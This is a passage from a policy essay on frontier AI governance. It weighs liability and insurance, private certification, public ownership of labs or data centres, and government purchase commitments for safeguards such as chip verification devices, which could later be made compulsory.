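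Liability works badly for catastrophes because a lab can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. On average the public would lose $50 billion, but the lab would lose only $10 billion. A $20 billion safeguard that removed the risk would therefore be worth its cost to the public, but the lab wouldn't buy it.

Requiring labs to carry insurance could help, although it may also make them less careful, since the insurer pays for part of the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers can more than make up for this by inspecting their customers, charging risky ones more and refusing to cover those that ignore safety standards. Insurers have sometimes failed to do so, and some have underpriced risks to win business. Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic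 risks, to encourage a single specialised insurer to form, ideally one that the labs own jointly. The law would bar a lab from using an insurer that it alone owns. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in the idea, though he says the company didn't fund the research.

Insurance is most useful where experts can estimate a risk but can't specify the best safeguard. An insurer could update its conditions every year without a new law. But in the largest catastrophes, the insurer, like the lab, couldn't pay more than it has.

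*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary certification scheme for AI developers. The government would authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. As with an AMC, the government would promise labs a reward for meeting a standard. This would cost the government little, but people harmed by misuse might lose their claim against the developer.

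Ball also argues that governance should focus on the company instead of a single model, because models change quickly. Certifiers could then examine a lab's internal models and research practices, which a contract for one product would not cover. However, the reward for joining is protection from lawsuits, so labs that don't expect to lose such cases have little reason to join. Certifiers might also compete for labs by being lenient, so Ball's plan includes safeguards against that.

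#### Public ownership

*The Proper Scope of Government* asks when a government should run a service itself instead of hiring a contractor. Hart and colleagues developed the theory with prisons in mind. Ownership matters because real contracts don't cover every situation, and the owner decides what to do in the situations they leave out. If a contract could cover everything, ownership wouldn't matter, because the government could write the same duties into a contract with a company or with its own employees.

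Suppose the manager of a facility could find a way to save $10 million, but it would do $8 million of damage to aspects of quality that the contract doesn't mention. Finding it would take $3 million worth of effort, so the project would lose $1 million overall. A private contractor would do it anyway, because the contractor keeps the whole saving and bears none of the damage. A public manager would need the government's approval and could get at most half of the $2 million net gain, so he wouldn't bother.

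Now suppose the same effort could instead improve quality by an amount worth $10 million after costs. The contractor would have to negotiate a higher price with the government. If they split the gain equally, the contractor would get $5 million and make the effort. A public manager could bargain over only half the gain if the government could get the other half by giving his idea to a replacement. He would get $2.5 million, too little to justify the effort. Private ownership therefore encourages both the useful innovation and the harmful saving.

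The case for public ownership is strongest when cost-cutting does serious damage that no contract can describe, and when innovation matters less. Frontier AI could do serious damage, but most of what labs do is innovation. If dangerous shortcuts are hard to specify, a purchase contract can't prevent them, while a government that owned the labs could forbid them as soon as it learned of them. But it might also lose much of the private effort that produces better models and safeguards.

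*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three forms a US national AI project could take: nationalising the developers, starting a separate government project, or forming a partnership with private companies. Putting every domestic lab under one owner would end the competition between them, which is the main source of risk in Gan's baseline. But the race with other countries would continue, and a government that wanted a military lead might develop AI as fast as any private owner.

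The basic model in *The Proper Scope of Government* assumes that officials act in the public interest. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government tried to remove limits the developer wanted to keep, is a reason to doubt this for AI. But the state may not need to own a whole lab. Hart and colleagues note that the right to use an asset can matter more than legal ownership, as when a government owns a prison but lets a company run it for some years. A government could similarly own a data centre and rent it to labs, keeping the right to decide anything the lease didn't cover. It would then have control over what labs did there, but not over their other computing power.

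### Buying a safeguard before requiring it

A purchase commitment and a rule can make up for each other's weaknesses. The purchase can show that a safeguard works and what it costs, and a rule can then require it of labs that would not have signed a contract. The government could buy the first 20,000 verification devices, watch how they perform for a year and then require them in every large data centre.

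The prospect of a rule would also reduce how much the government has to promise. In the earlier example, a firm needed a margin of $1.4 billion to start the research. If the firm thinks there is an even chance that success will be followed by a rule that brings it another $800 million in profit, it can accept a margin of $1 billion. The cap on the price of later sales would then matter even more, because the only maker of a legally required device could otherwise charge almost anything.

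The choice of contract recipient matters because frontier labs and independent suppliers have different incentives. A lab that proves a costly safeguard feasible may then be required to install it everywhere, so it has a reason to fail the test or report that the work is harder than expected. An independent supplier wants that requirement because it would create a market for its product. The supplier also has a reason to exaggerate how well the product works, but an independent test can check that claim more easily than a lab's claim that something is impossible.

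Carbon removal is a partial precedent for using purchases to build the evidence a rule needs. Frontier's suppliers have made verified deliveries, so a government that wants to require removal can now point to methods that have worked. But it is unclear whether Frontier's purchases contributed to the laws that now create demand for removal, and the case isn't an example of a government buying a safeguard, testing it and then making it compulsory.

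Once a rule requiring chip location checks seemed possible, Nvidia began to adopt them without a purchase commitment. If a safeguard is this cheap and nearly ready, the prospect of a rule may be enough to get firms to adopt it, and a purchase commitment would mostly pay for what they were about to do anyway.

For a safeguard that still needs expensive development, the government could pass the rule when it signs the purchase contract but delay the date it takes effect. The rule might take effect 18 months after two independent suppliers pass the test at a price below $4,000 a device. Suppliers would then know what they had to achieve to sell to the larger market, and labs would have time to prepare. If no supplier passed, the rule would never take effect, and labs wouldn't have to buy something that didn't work.
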